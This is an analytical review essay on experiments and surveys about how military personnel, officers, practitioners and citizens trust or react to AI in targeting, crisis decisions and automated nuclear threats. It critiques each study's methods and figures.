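Explanations could also help people by giving them something to check, which may expose a careless inference, or harm them by making even a wrong recommendation look better founded. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that explanations can help people who trust a machine too much. In the Israeli experiment, source data instead moved participants towards a machine that they had trusted less than a human. Both results fit the idea that explanations help people tell good advice from bad, but the Israeli result would look the same if the source data simply reassured people. A test would need to include recommendations that the source data contradicts and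 measure whether showing the data reduces approval of them.

The blog reader also reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If that summary is right, approval depends partly on the person deciding, whatever the source of the intelligence.

### A robot that disagrees at random

In the American experiments, by Holbrook and colleagues, participants tried to remember whether an image had carried an enemy or a civilian symbol, and a robot then gave a random opinion. At the end of each of the 12 rounds, they chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot introduced itself as fallible and stressed that the decision belonged to the participants.

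When the robot disagreed, participants went against their first judgement in deciding whether to fire in 61.9% of cases in the first experiment and 66.7% in the second. The robot disagreed half the time, so it changed about a third of all decisions.

Participants were not indifferent to killing, since those who had first classified a target as a civilian were less likely to change their minds than those who had first classified it as an enemy. The robot's appearance mattered little. A physically present humanoid had no more influence than a projected one. In the online experiment, participants reversed 67.9% of the classifications disputed by a talking humanoid and 65.1% of those disputed by a machine that only displayed its verdict in a text box. Ordinary software would therefore probably produce most of the effect.

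People who changed their answer to match the robot's did not become more confident. In the first experiment, their average confidence was 49 out of 100 before the change and 48 after. Under the switching rule from the aircraft task, following the robot is still reasonable for someone who believes it is more accurate than they are. The online participants believed this on average, but they were mistaken, because the robot answered at random.

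Holbrook and colleagues did not include a human adviser, so their results cannot show whether a machine has more influence than a person would. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, made that comparison with 62 US military cadets. As part of a course, 41 of the cadets worked for three months with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one on tasks such as checking targets. The cadets then faced a war dilemma with five options, ranging from one in which all the soldiers would die and all the civilians would live (about 6 million deaths) to one in which all the civilians would die and all the soldiers would live (about 4 million deaths).

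The assistant first recommended minimising total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human assistant. The assistant then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of these 30 cadets changed their answer again. Just over half of the 30 returned to their original answer.

The rates for the robot and the human are almost identical, at 49% and 48%, but with groups this small the margin of error on the difference is about 26 points. The study also had no group that was asked again without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers only because they were asked again. Still, it suggests that people can be easily swayed by advice without being especially susceptible to advice from a machine.

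### Labels on a gunner's screen

In the Australian experiment, the AI did not give an opinion on whether to shoot. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 officer cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each cadet played a gunner using a remotely controlled weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The cadets watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which an unknown person approached, and could shoot by clicking the mouse. The rules allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

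The researchers filmed two series of clips. In one, a person in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Some clips carried correct or incorrect labels like those of commercial object-recognition software. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it followed the rules and the laws of war.

Labels made no statistically significant difference in either series. Dobos and colleagues conclude that the cadets trusted their own eyes enough to give the AI little weight. The cadets may have done so partly because the researchers had told them the labels might be wrong. That warning cannot be the whole explanation, since Holbrook's robot also said it could be wrong and people still followed its advice.

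The published coefficients show that the cadets' confidence was sometimes misplaced. If the model is an ordinary logit, they imply that in the clearer cabin clips the cadets decided correctly about 93% of the time when the person held a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the person held a camera, because they usually chose to shoot. In the other series they were right at least 87% of the time, so the labels could do little to improve their decisions.

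Correct labels could have saved the most fictional lives in the camera clips, but the cadets did no better with them there. They may have mistaken the camera for a weapon and ignored the label, or they may have thought the approach itself was hostile, which would have made the label irrelevant. The estimate is also imprecise, and a correct label could have moved the 29% to anywhere between about 22% and 38%. In the lower-resolution cabin clips, cadets did somewhat better with labels than without (p ≈ 0.08), but this may well be chance, because wrong labels helped at least as much as correct ones.

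### Why the results differ

| | Israeli experiments | American robot experiments | Australian experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | 2,015 military personnel | 135 people in a university sample and 423 online | 81 officer cadets |
| Comparison for the AI | Human intelligence | The participant's own first answer | The same clips without labels or with wrong ones |
| Answer before advice | None | Yes, with a confidence rating | None; labels appeared in the clip |
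| Evidence to check | Intelligence on the screen | Memory of an image | Video of the person |
| Stakes in the story | Civilians whom the strike would harm | Civilians, including children, killed by mistake | Colleagues under threat, or a harmless stranger |
| Result | Fewer approvals on AI advice | Most disputed decisions reversed | No detectable effect |

The Israeli and American results are compatible, because Holbrook compared the AI's advice with no advice and Shereshevsky compared it with a human's. If the same people approved 30% of a set of strikes with no recommendation, 50% when software recommended them and 60% when an officer did, Holbrook's method would show a strong pull towards the machine and Shereshevsky's would show a preference for the human.

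The American and Australian results probably differ mainly because participants differed in what they could check. Holbrook's participants had only their memory to go on, while the Australian cadets could watch the person for the whole clip. The West Point cadets, who could check each aircraft against a guide, also rarely changed their answers.

Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments committed to an answer before they heard the AI's advice, but this did not protect them from bad advice. Holbrook and colleagues nevertheless suggest making people deliberate before they see an AI's recommendation. The format may even have encouraged reversals, because a person who has just heard a disagreement and must answer the same question again may take this as a hint to reconsider. Participants in the Israeli and Australian experiments made one decision and faced no such prompt.

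The participants also differed. Israeli personnel could picture the human analysts as colleagues with training and a chain of command, while people recruited online had no reason to trust their own memory over a robot's. But military experience alone does not seem to be enough, since half of the cadets in Tossell's study changed their answers. Being observed could matter too. A commenter on Schneier's blog, citing reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza, asked whether personnel would scrutinise a machine as carefully when no researcher was watching.

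The stakes explain less of the difference in results than one might expect, because participants in every experiment were told that a mistake could kill innocent people. The deaths were also hypothetical in every case. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task did not resemble military procedures and was not particularly stressful, and they recommend testing people with relevant expertise. Shereshevsky calls the Israeli work "a single study with clear limitations" and wants research into when people rely on AI more and when they rely on it less.

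### Targets by the thousand

Even if officers distrust targeting software, they may approve far more strikes with it than without it. Shereshevsky considers this a deeper risk than automation bias, and develops the argument with the legal scholar Yuval Shany. The laws of war do not oblige an army to attack every lawful target. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find enough targets. Software weakens that last limit. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human-led process finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 in a day, which would be more than 18,000 in a year.

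A modest aversion to AI cannot offset growth on that scale. Suppose analysts propose 100 strikes and officers approve 60%. If software proposes 1,000 and the officers, being more sceptical, approve only 50%, the number of approved strikes rises from 60 to 500. To keep it at 60, they would have to reject 94% of the proposals.

Real targeting staffs have reported gains of a similar size. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, write that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System did with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites the IDF's announcement that it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war in Gaza, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. That is at least about three times the daily rate. Ben Daniel argues that when officers approve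 targets by the thousand, a human signature on each one shows very little about who is being killed or why.

The number of proposals also affects how carefully officers can judge them. In an eight-hour shift, an officer has 48 minutes for each of ten proposals but less than a minute for each of 500. At 20 seconds each, the officer could approve 1,440. The source data that narrowed the gap in the Israeli experiment helps only officers who have time to read it. The Jerusalem Post reports that the IDF acknowledges more mistakes in complex operations when people have less time to understand the battlefield.

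The proportionality rule currently forbids civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Shereshevsky and Shany propose stricter rules for strikes that use decision-support software. Such strikes could be presumed illegal above a fixed level of civilian harm, or lawful only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that states would struggle to agree on what counts as high value, and that a fixed limit might encourage the defending side to hide more of its forces among civilians.

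This argument is theoretical, as Shereshevsky says, and the figures from Gaza do not settle it. The total of 15,000 does not show how many targets came from Habsora or Lavender, or how many the IDF would have found without them. Ben Daniel believes that Israel could not have killed on such a scale without AI. But the same article recounts a cabinet exchange about 48 hours into the war, first reported by the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. When the chief of staff explained that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu replied that he did not care about targets and told him to bring down buildings. A government with that attitude might have bombed as heavily with fewer targets. Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies without these systems would destroy much less in a war of such enmity.

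## What officers and citizens say they would trust

Senior officers influence which AI systems a military buys and how much to delegate to those systems, long before any officer approves a strike on a system's advice. Elected governments must defend these decisions to the public. Researchers have asked both senior officers and the public which kinds of military AI they would trust or accept. Respondents in these surveys receive no advice and make no decisions in a crisis, so the results measure attitudes rather than behaviour.

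### Nine features of an imaginary system

In October 2023, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges took part in a conjoint experiment described in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026). The American armed forces draw their future generals and admirals from these schools. Most respondents were aged 36 to 55. Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, producing more than 800 ratings, according to an earlier article by Lushenko for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

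Each officer imagined a large war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. A computer randomly set nine features of the technology: where it operated (on the ground, in the air or in space), its purpose, its precision, how much control it left to humans, how many civilians died, how many soldiers it saved, how much it helped the mission, who regulated it, and which other country had adopted it. Each officer rated their trust in nine such systems from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust).

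Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral. As a check on careless answers, the officers rated the same system before and after the nine tasks, and their two answers agreed 87% of the time.

The main statistic in a conjoint experiment is the average marginal component effect, which is the average change in the answer when one feature switches from one value to another while the other features vary at random. For example, systems with maximum precision have an average rating of 0.70 and systems with moderate precision have an average of 0.59, so the effect of maximum rather than moderate precision is 0.11. This difference needs no further adjustment because the computer drew the other eight features independently, so both sets of systems should have about the same mixture of purposes, death tolls and other features.

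The officers gave ratings, so this number is a change in their average rating, although Lushenko describes it as a change in the probability of trust. On the original five-point scale, 0.70 is 3.8 and 0.59 is about 3.4, so going from moderate to maximum precision changed the average rating by less than half a point.

An average can hide large differences between cases. If precision raised trust by 0.44 for strikes, which made up a quarter of the systems, and had no effect on the rest, the average effect would be 0.11. The average also includes some odd systems, since one for relaying messages could be paired with a large number of civilian deaths, as Lushenko acknowledges.

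### What moved the officers

| Feature | Comparison | Effect on trust (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | Highest number instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Precision | Maximum instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Human control | Fully autonomous instead of shared control | −0.09 |
| Regulation | International instead of none | +0.09 |
| Purpose | Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| Purpose | Protection instead of strikes | +0.05 |
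| Contribution to the mission | High instead of medium | +0.05 |
| Where it operates | Ground or space instead of air | None detected |
| Other adopters | Rivals, allies or partners | None detected |

Civilian deaths affected trust far more than any other feature. If the effects simply add up, a system with maximum precision, international regulation and a high contribution to the mission gains 0.25 over one with moderate precision, no regulation and a medium contribution. This is less than the 0.31 it loses if it kills the highest number of civilians. Systems that killed the most civilians averaged 0.47, slightly on the side of distrust, while ratings for the features that made no difference were around 0.65.

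Officers also gave lower ratings to systems that saved few soldiers, and some weighed soldiers saved against civilians killed. One wrote of accepting civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the argument that remote weapons have eroded soldiers' moral restraint. But the evidence is about how officers judge a death toll stated on a questionnaire, and a commander who has to guess the toll is in a much harder position.

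The officers preferred shared human-machine control to both full autonomy and manual operation. They rated systems with shared control at 0.68 and fully autonomous ones at 0.59. Combining full autonomy with strikes lowered trust by 0.12. One officer wanted precision above 95% from strike systems that had no human to hold accountable.

Systems under international regulation averaged 0.67 and systems under American regulation 0.66, a difference well within the margin of error, although Lushenko puts special emphasis on international regulation. The officers evidently preferred some regulation to none, but the experiment gives little evidence that they cared who did the regulating.

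The finding that other adopters had no effect is less certain. Each of the six countries appeared in only about 135 ratings, so the experiment could have missed an effect as small as that of a high contribution to the mission.

The ratings may also measure whether officers found the outcome acceptable rather than whether they trusted the technology. Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. But the description already stated how the technology had performed, including the number of dead. A system that always kills 1,000 civilians is predictable, so an officer who gives it a low rating is probably expressing disapproval of the result. Such disapproval may account for much of the largest effect in the experiment.

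### Battlefield or war room

Lushenko presents the results as evidence of trust in AI for "strategic-level decision-making", the level at which leaders debate whether to use force abroad, but the scenario contains no such debate. The war has already begun, the Army has already adopted the technology, and the features describe weapons and sensors in use. No leader receives a recommendation or has to respond to a rival government. The Modern War Institute article, which the Brookings Institution reprinted as *Trust but verify* (2024), describes the same experiment as a study of trust in AI "on the battlefield".

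Lushenko argues that officers' attitudes toward AI carry over from one level of war to another. Because senior officers are responsible for turning battlefield operations into campaigns, and campaigns into strategic results such as deterrence, they may apply the same standards to AI at every level. Research on senior British officers at a staff college is consistent with this. They judged AI for tactical, operational and strategic decisions by a defined set of factors, largely similar to those American officers used. Scholars who disagree can test the argument by adding scenarios about deterrence or ending a war to the questionnaire.

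Another experiment from the same month and the same colleges weakens this argument. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, gave each officer one of five descriptions. Four specified whether AI supported tactical or strategic decisions and whether humans or machines had oversight, and the fifth specified neither. Compared with the fifth, trust in AI for strategic decisions was 18.8% lower under machine oversight and 10.5% lower under human oversight. Officers rated support separately, and it was highest for tactical AI under machine oversight, about 6.5% above the fifth description.

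Officers' attitude to machine oversight changed considerably with the level of decision, which suggests that they do not apply one standard everywhere. The 2026 article itself cites research showing that service members distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room.

Some of the officers' standards for strike systems probably also apply to decisions about war. People who want a human involved in a strike would probably not want a machine to decide whether to go to war. A precision requirement is harder to apply. Engineers can count how often a system misidentifies a tank, but nobody can measure how often a recommendation to blockade a port is correct, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. An officer who asks for 95% precision from a strike system has no equivalent figure to ask for from a system that predicts how a foreign leader will react.

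### Cadets and the familiarity argument

In November 2023, Lushenko extended the conjoint survey to cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares students at American universities to become officers. Nearly 500 completed it. According to the Modern War Institute article, the cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to the mission.

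This matters because precision was the officers' second-largest demand. A cadet who tolerates more misidentified targets in exchange for success might, a few years later, use the same software differently from a colonel. But the groups differ in more than age. The colonels have decades of experience, and many people who enter officer training leave the armed forces long before they reach a war college.

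*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), by Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow, challenges the common assumption that junior personnel will simply trust AI. The two discuss their research with the philosopher Adam Henschke in *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a US Army War College podcast. Lushenko says there that military culture has taught senior officers to support systems they do not trust, and that cadets can be trained to trust "minotaur warfare", in which AI directs human soldiers in combat. Establishing the claim about training would require comparing cadets who had received it with cadets who had not.

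Sparrow doubts that armies should defer to the young merely because they grew up with computers. People who are used to a technology may understand it better, or they may have stopped noticing its flaws. Henschke adds that whether people trust a machine is a separate question from whether it deserves their trust. The podcast and the surveys contain data only on whether people trust machines.

### Where practitioners draw lines

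Between April and July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked 111 national security practitioners more than 70 questions. Of these practitioners, 87% had worked for the US government. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of those who answered, 96% said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% said that AI should not autonomously control the systems through which leaders command nuclear forces.

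Agreement was weaker on other items. Bans on autonomous military action had 70% support, a ban on autonomous cyber operations had 67%, and a ban on letting AI escalate operations autonomously, the item closest to a crisis decision, had 65%. Only 56% supported a ban on lethal autonomy without human authorisation.

The last figure is puzzling because anyone who wants to forbid all autonomous military action should also want to forbid killing without authorisation. The 14-point gap between the two answers suggests that respondents read the items differently, perhaps thinking of missile defences that must fire before a person can react. This is a reason not to treat any of these percentages as a precise measure of opposition.

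The practitioners ranked AI that speeds up decisions beyond human command as the greatest military risk, and 54% believed that AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China. They were still enthusiastic about AI that informs decisions. When asked which functions could gain most from AI, they most often chose cybersecurity (78%), followed by intelligence analysis and early warning (73%). They would therefore use AI in the warnings that leaders receive in a crisis and keep a person in charge of the response.

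Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited through professional networks, and 111 of the 350 people they invited responded. Of the respondents, 85% worked on AI risks and opportunities in their jobs, and the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence, supported the project. People worried about AI may therefore be overrepresented. The survey did not randomly vary its questions, so it records practitioners' views but cannot isolate what would change them.

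### Citizens in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) uses a survey that Ipsos conducted in January 2026 with 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. Respondents rated the appropriateness of six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. Three uses were non-lethal, such as analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes. The three lethal uses were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

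On average, people in every country were more comfortable with the non-lethal uses. The autonomous defence system was the least popular use everywhere, but its average score fell below the middle of the 1-to-7 scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The paper gives the middle as 3.5 in one place, but it is 4.) So most publics were mildly willing to accept even the use they liked least, although a system that attacked instead of defending might well have scored lower.

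Jungherr and colleagues examined whether people judge military AI as a kind of AI, as a moral question about machines that kill, or as a kind of military power. They combined the six answers into one score measuring support for military AI and estimated how it varied with each person's other opinions. Support was most strongly associated with belief in the benefits of AI for society. With other opinions held constant, people one point higher on the seven-point benefits scale scored 0.45 points higher on support. People one point higher on hawkishness, meaning readiness to use military force, scored 0.17 points higher.

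Moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no association with the combined score (−0.01). It did matter for the autonomous defence system alone, but belief in AI's benefits was about four times as strong a predictor. Most people apparently do not extend this objection to software that reads satellite images.

People who see AI as risky were slightly more supportive of its military use, by 0.10 per point, although Jungherr and colleagues had expected them to oppose it. The researchers suggest that some respondents may fear AI in a rival's hands and want their own country to have it too, or that people who consider AI important rate both its benefits and its risks highly.

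A simpler explanation is that some people choose high numbers on any scale. That habit would create positive associations between unrelated opinions, and could also inflate the figure for benefits and hide some of the effect of moral objections. In any case, the survey measured everything at one time, so it cannot show that learning to like chatbots makes people like military AI.

### How much countries differ

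Nationality explained only about 5% of the variation in support. Based on the reported variances, a typical country's average was about 0.3 points from the nine-country average, while a typical person was about 1.25 points from their own country's average. Differences in opinions such as optimism about AI and hawkishness accounted for nearly half of the variation between countries.

Support was higher in China and Taiwan, where people also distinguished less between lethal and non-lethal uses than Europeans did. Because China and Taiwan could go to war with each other, it is hard to attribute their publics' views to either one's political system. Statistical tests of whether people in different countries use a scale in the same way supported comparing national averages for the lethal and non-lethal scores separately, but not for the combined score.

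People who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain. In Britain and the United States, support was higher among people who trusted the United States. These associations are small. In Finland, Italy and Spain, a six-point move from complete trust in Russia to complete distrust would raise predicted support by only about 0.3 points. Trust in China made no clear difference anywhere, including Taiwan. The survey did not cover Ukraine, Israel or Russia, where people have more direct reasons to have an opinion.

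### What the two groups weigh

Both officers and citizens prefer non-lethal uses of AI and object most to machines that kill without human control. Officers also react strongly to civilian deaths and precision. Jungherr and colleagues did not vary either in their public survey, so it has no comparable result. Their respondents might have cared just as much had they been told how many civilians each system would kill.

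Lushenko varied the AI system while keeping the group of officers the same, which shows what features raise or lower trust. Jungherr and colleagues instead compared different people's responses to the same six uses to find out who is supportive. Researchers would need to give officers and citizens the same descriptions to learn whether the two groups differ.

Officers and citizens look fairly similar where there is evidence on both. In the 2023 experiment, officers who thought that military force was necessary to maintain global order were more supportive of military AI, as hawkish citizens were. Officers who believed that other countries' adoption of AI compelled the United States to adopt it also trusted it more. This resembles the explanation that worried citizens support military AI because they fear rivals. Yet in the conjoint experiment, naming China or Russia as an adopter did not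 raise trust. Officers' belief that the United States must follow other countries may be part of a general outlook that makes them favour AI, in which case news that a rival had adopted it would change few minds.

### From stated trust to use

Officers can use systems they do not trust. The officers in the 2023 experiment supported tactical AI under machine oversight more than they trusted it, and Lushenko notes that they may have no choice but to adopt AI if their superiors order it. Low trust ratings may therefore predict complaints or workarounds better than they predict refusal.

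People who set high standards for AI in a survey may still use it carelessly. The West Point cadets and the young civilians in the aircraft test reported almost equal trust in AI, but the civilians followed wrong advice about twice as often. The conjoint survey also gave officers reliable information about each system's precision, which they may not have in a real crisis.

The preference for human control is particularly weak evidence about behaviour, because people can have control and still rely too much on a machine. Holbrook's robot told participants that the decision was theirs, and most gave way when it disagreed. A president who adopts an AI system's assessment without question is also making the decision, so the system's error could determine the outcome even with the human decision-maker that 96% of practitioners insist on.

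Lushenko concedes that the survey did not reproduce the sleep loss and anxiety of a crisis, and cites research in which users' high initial trust in AI fell as they saw it make errors. Fatigue could make officers rely on a system more, while seeing its errors could make them rely on it less. Researchers could have officers rate a system and then put the same officers through a simulated crisis in which it advises them, to see whether those who rated it higher follow its advice more often.

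## Responding to a rival's machines: survey experiments on retaliation and threats

Officers who weigh an AI system's advice are using their own side's system. In a dispute between states, leaders must also respond to a rival's machines and decide what to do when the rival destroys one of theirs.

### Losing a machine

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into Turkish airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. The next month Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested whether having a crew on board affects the response by running a wargame with 28 people with military experience, divided into seven teams. Each team acted as a US planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response after Katunia, a fictional country, shot down an American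 reconnaissance aircraft over a US ally's territory. For four teams the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, and for the other three it was a crewed plane with four people on board, all of whom died.

None of the four drone teams recommended a strike. They preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force, and one officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." All three crewed-aircraft teams recommended strikes. If the type of aircraft had no effect and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes regardless, the probability that all three would be crewed-aircraft teams is 1 in 35.

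In the games, losing the crewed aircraft also meant losing four lives, so Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 US officers about a similar shootdown to separate the two effects. The officers chose among five responses, from no action to a limited air strike on the missile site. On average, they chose more forceful responses when the aircraft had a pilot, even if the pilot survived.

Players in both kinds of game talked more about preventing the next attack than about revenge. One of them argued for hitting the missile launcher because Katunia would otherwise conclude that it could shoot down Americans. The same reasoning implies that restraint after losing a drone could encourage further attacks, and in another wargame Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expected no retaliation. In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) therefore argues that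 drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to grow. If drones doubled the number of incidents and halved the chance that each one grew, there would be as many wider conflicts as before.

### Intelligence from an AI, and accidents caused by one

A human pilot flies a Predator remotely. In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) studied machines that take over some of the human's judgment. In two survey experiments, US national security experts read about a crisis between states in which either AI or people did a particular job.

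The American experts were less likely to take military action when an AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. The Israeli personnel in the targeting experiments showed the same preference, although they were judging single targets rather than deciding whether to use force against another state.

In the invented strait crisis, distrust of an AI's report can prevent a strike or cause one, depending on the circumstances. Suppose A's government will strike if it is more than 70% sure that B laid the mine, and is 30% sure before it receives a report that blames B. If analysts wrote the report, and the government thinks they are nine times as likely to blame B when B is guilty as when B is innocent, it becomes 79% sure and strikes. If an AI wrote the report, and the government thinks the AI is only three times as likely to blame B when B is guilty, it becomes 56% sure and holds back.

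Now suppose that B has been making threats and the government begins 90% sure of B's guilt, but the report clears B. With the same weights, the government is 50% sure after the analysts' report and holds back, but it is still 75% sure after the AI's report, so it strikes. Leaders who discount an AI's warnings will also discount its reassurances, which may matter more in a tense crisis.

In the other experiment, a rival state's accident killed American troops. The accident involved either an AI-enabled weapon or only human operators. The experts thought retaliation was more justified when it involved the AI weapon. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg infer that practitioners forgive an AI system less readily than a human who makes a similar mistake. The volunteers in the forecasting studies by Dietvorst and colleagues stopped relying on a model after it made mistakes, whereas the security experts were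 willing to punish the state that owned the weapon.

Respondents may have had several reasons. They might blame a human error on one careless operator and a machine's error on the government that chose to deploy it. They might fear a repeat, because every copy of a weapon runs the same software and would share any flaw. Or they might doubt that it was an accident. Withdrawing the weapon would address the fear of a repeat, while sharing its data logs would address the suspicion of intent. An experiment could distinguish these reasons by randomly varying whether the rival grounds its weapons or releases the logs, and then asking the same question about retaliation.

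*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) proposes an agreement that would serve some of these purposes. It would be modeled on the Cold War Incidents at Sea Agreement between the American and Soviet navies, and would give states a forum for sharing information about the military systems they deploy that use machine learning. Judging by the experts' answers, such a forum would be most useful just after a fatal accident, when leaders are least willing to listen to explanations.

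The paper's abstract gives the direction of the two effects but not their size, so it doesn't show how many decisions either one would change. It is also easier to judge that an accident deserves retaliation than to order it. The experts knew from the scenario that the deaths were accidental, whereas the people in Chivvis and Kavanagh's workshop had to guess at intent. In the Cato Institute's *Perceptions of AI and Crisis Decision Making*, Lin-Greenberg notes that theories of how states behave often rest on how leaders perceive or misperceive a rival. The experiment suggests that an AI weapon can worsen a dispute even when the victims correctly perceive that the deaths were accidental.

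Together, the drone and AI experiments suggest that replacing people with machines eases a crisis when the other side destroys the machines but worsens it when the machines kill people. A state that patrols a disputed strait with autonomous armed boats could face both situations. No experiment has tested both effects in the same scenario, so it is unclear which would be stronger.

### A nuclear threat that a computer carries out

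A state that wants to frighten its rival may see the rival's distrust of machines as an advantage. The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear confrontation to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the car, because the other driver then knows that they must swerve to avoid a crash. Nuclear threats against a nuclear-armed state are hard to believe because carrying them out would invite devastating retaliation, but a computer set to launch automatically would do so regardless of that retaliation.

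The Soviet Union built something close to this, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter, although Horowitz notes that accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it. Once switched on, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to check for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an official in a protected bunker, who would have made the final decision.

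Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether full automation makes a threat more believable. Their respondents imagined a Russian invasion in 2030 of Estonia, a NATO member that Britain would be obliged to help defend. Everyone first read a vague threat, in which President Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. They then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. In one version humans would decide whether to launch, while in the other Russia's AI systems would launch automatically when its early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Respondents also learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and, in the automated version, that Russia had switched the system on.

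The researchers ran the experiment three times. In September 2023 they recruited 800 British citizens, each of whom read one of the two explicit threats. In February 2024 they repeated it with about 1,060 others, after removing two sentences that stressed whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. In October 2024 they surveyed 117 Members of Parliament (MPs), whose party mix was close to that of the House of Commons. The MPs read both explicit threats in random order.

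Making the threat explicit had a clear effect on the first group of citizens. After the vague threat, 35% thought Russia would more likely than not use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56% after an explicit one. Support for crossing the line with missiles and strike aircraft fell from 54% to 45%. Automation also had an effect. People who read about the automated system put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide, and 20% of them strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11% of the others. In the second group, automation again made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was not statistically significant.

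The MPs reacted much less strongly:

| MPs' average answers | Vague threat | Nuclear threat, human decides | Nuclear threat, automatic launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of mistaken nuclear use if NATO does not cross it | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

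Among MPs, making the threat explicit accounted for nearly all the gain in credibility. Automation added about half a point, well within the margin of error. Support for crossing the line was about 9 points lower under the automated threat than under the other explicit threat, a difference of ten or eleven MPs. If the seven-point scale runs from 1 to 7, the average MP still favoured crossing the line under every version of the threat.

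At one point the paper says that 40% of MPs believed Putin would use nuclear weapons, compared with a majority of the public. However, the figures appear to be averages of the MPs' own estimates of how likely this was, not the share who believed it. An average of 39% could come from many MPs who think nuclear use quite possible or from fewer who think it nearly certain, so the gap between MPs and the public is probably real but hard to measure from these numbers.

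Schwartz and Horowitz offer two possible reasons why MPs would give way more often to a threat that they found no more believable. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system with which nobody can negotiate, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. They may also have expected voters to forgive a retreat more easily if they could cite the unprecedented nature of the machine. Another possibility is that MPs who read two nearly identical threats in a row noticed the difference and felt they should change their answer. The researchers cite studies that found little distortion of this kind in similar designs. Still, the difference rests on a small sample and on one of several outcomes they measured.

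### What the threat is worth in bargaining

An automated system might also launch when nobody has crossed the line, which changes the target's calculation. Let p be the chance of a nuclear attack if NATO crosses the line and q the chance of a mistaken attack if it does not. Let D be the damage from an attack and G the value of defending Estonia with missiles and aircraft. Crossing the line is worth G − pD to NATO and staying behind it is worth −qD, so NATO should cross whenever G is greater than (p − q)D. The strength of the threat depends on the difference between the two risks, so raising both by the same amount gives NATO no extra reason to comply.

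Automation seems to have raised both p and q. In the first group of citizens, it added about 12 points to p and just over 13 to q, so the difference between them did not grow. Among MPs, the difference was 12.2 points when a human would decide and 10.9 when the launch was automatic. By this calculation, the automated threat should have been no more effective than the ordinary one, and perhaps slightly less.

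Respondents nevertheless opposed crossing the line more often when the launch was automatic, which suggests that they reacted to how dangerous the whole situation felt. Schwartz and Horowitz allow for this, arguing that fear of accidents may itself push a target to back down. Backing down for that reason would make sense if it led Russia to switch the system off, but the threat in the scenario included no such promise. A target that thought it through might respond to an unreliable doomsday machine by trying to end the danger in some other way, such as sabotaging the system.

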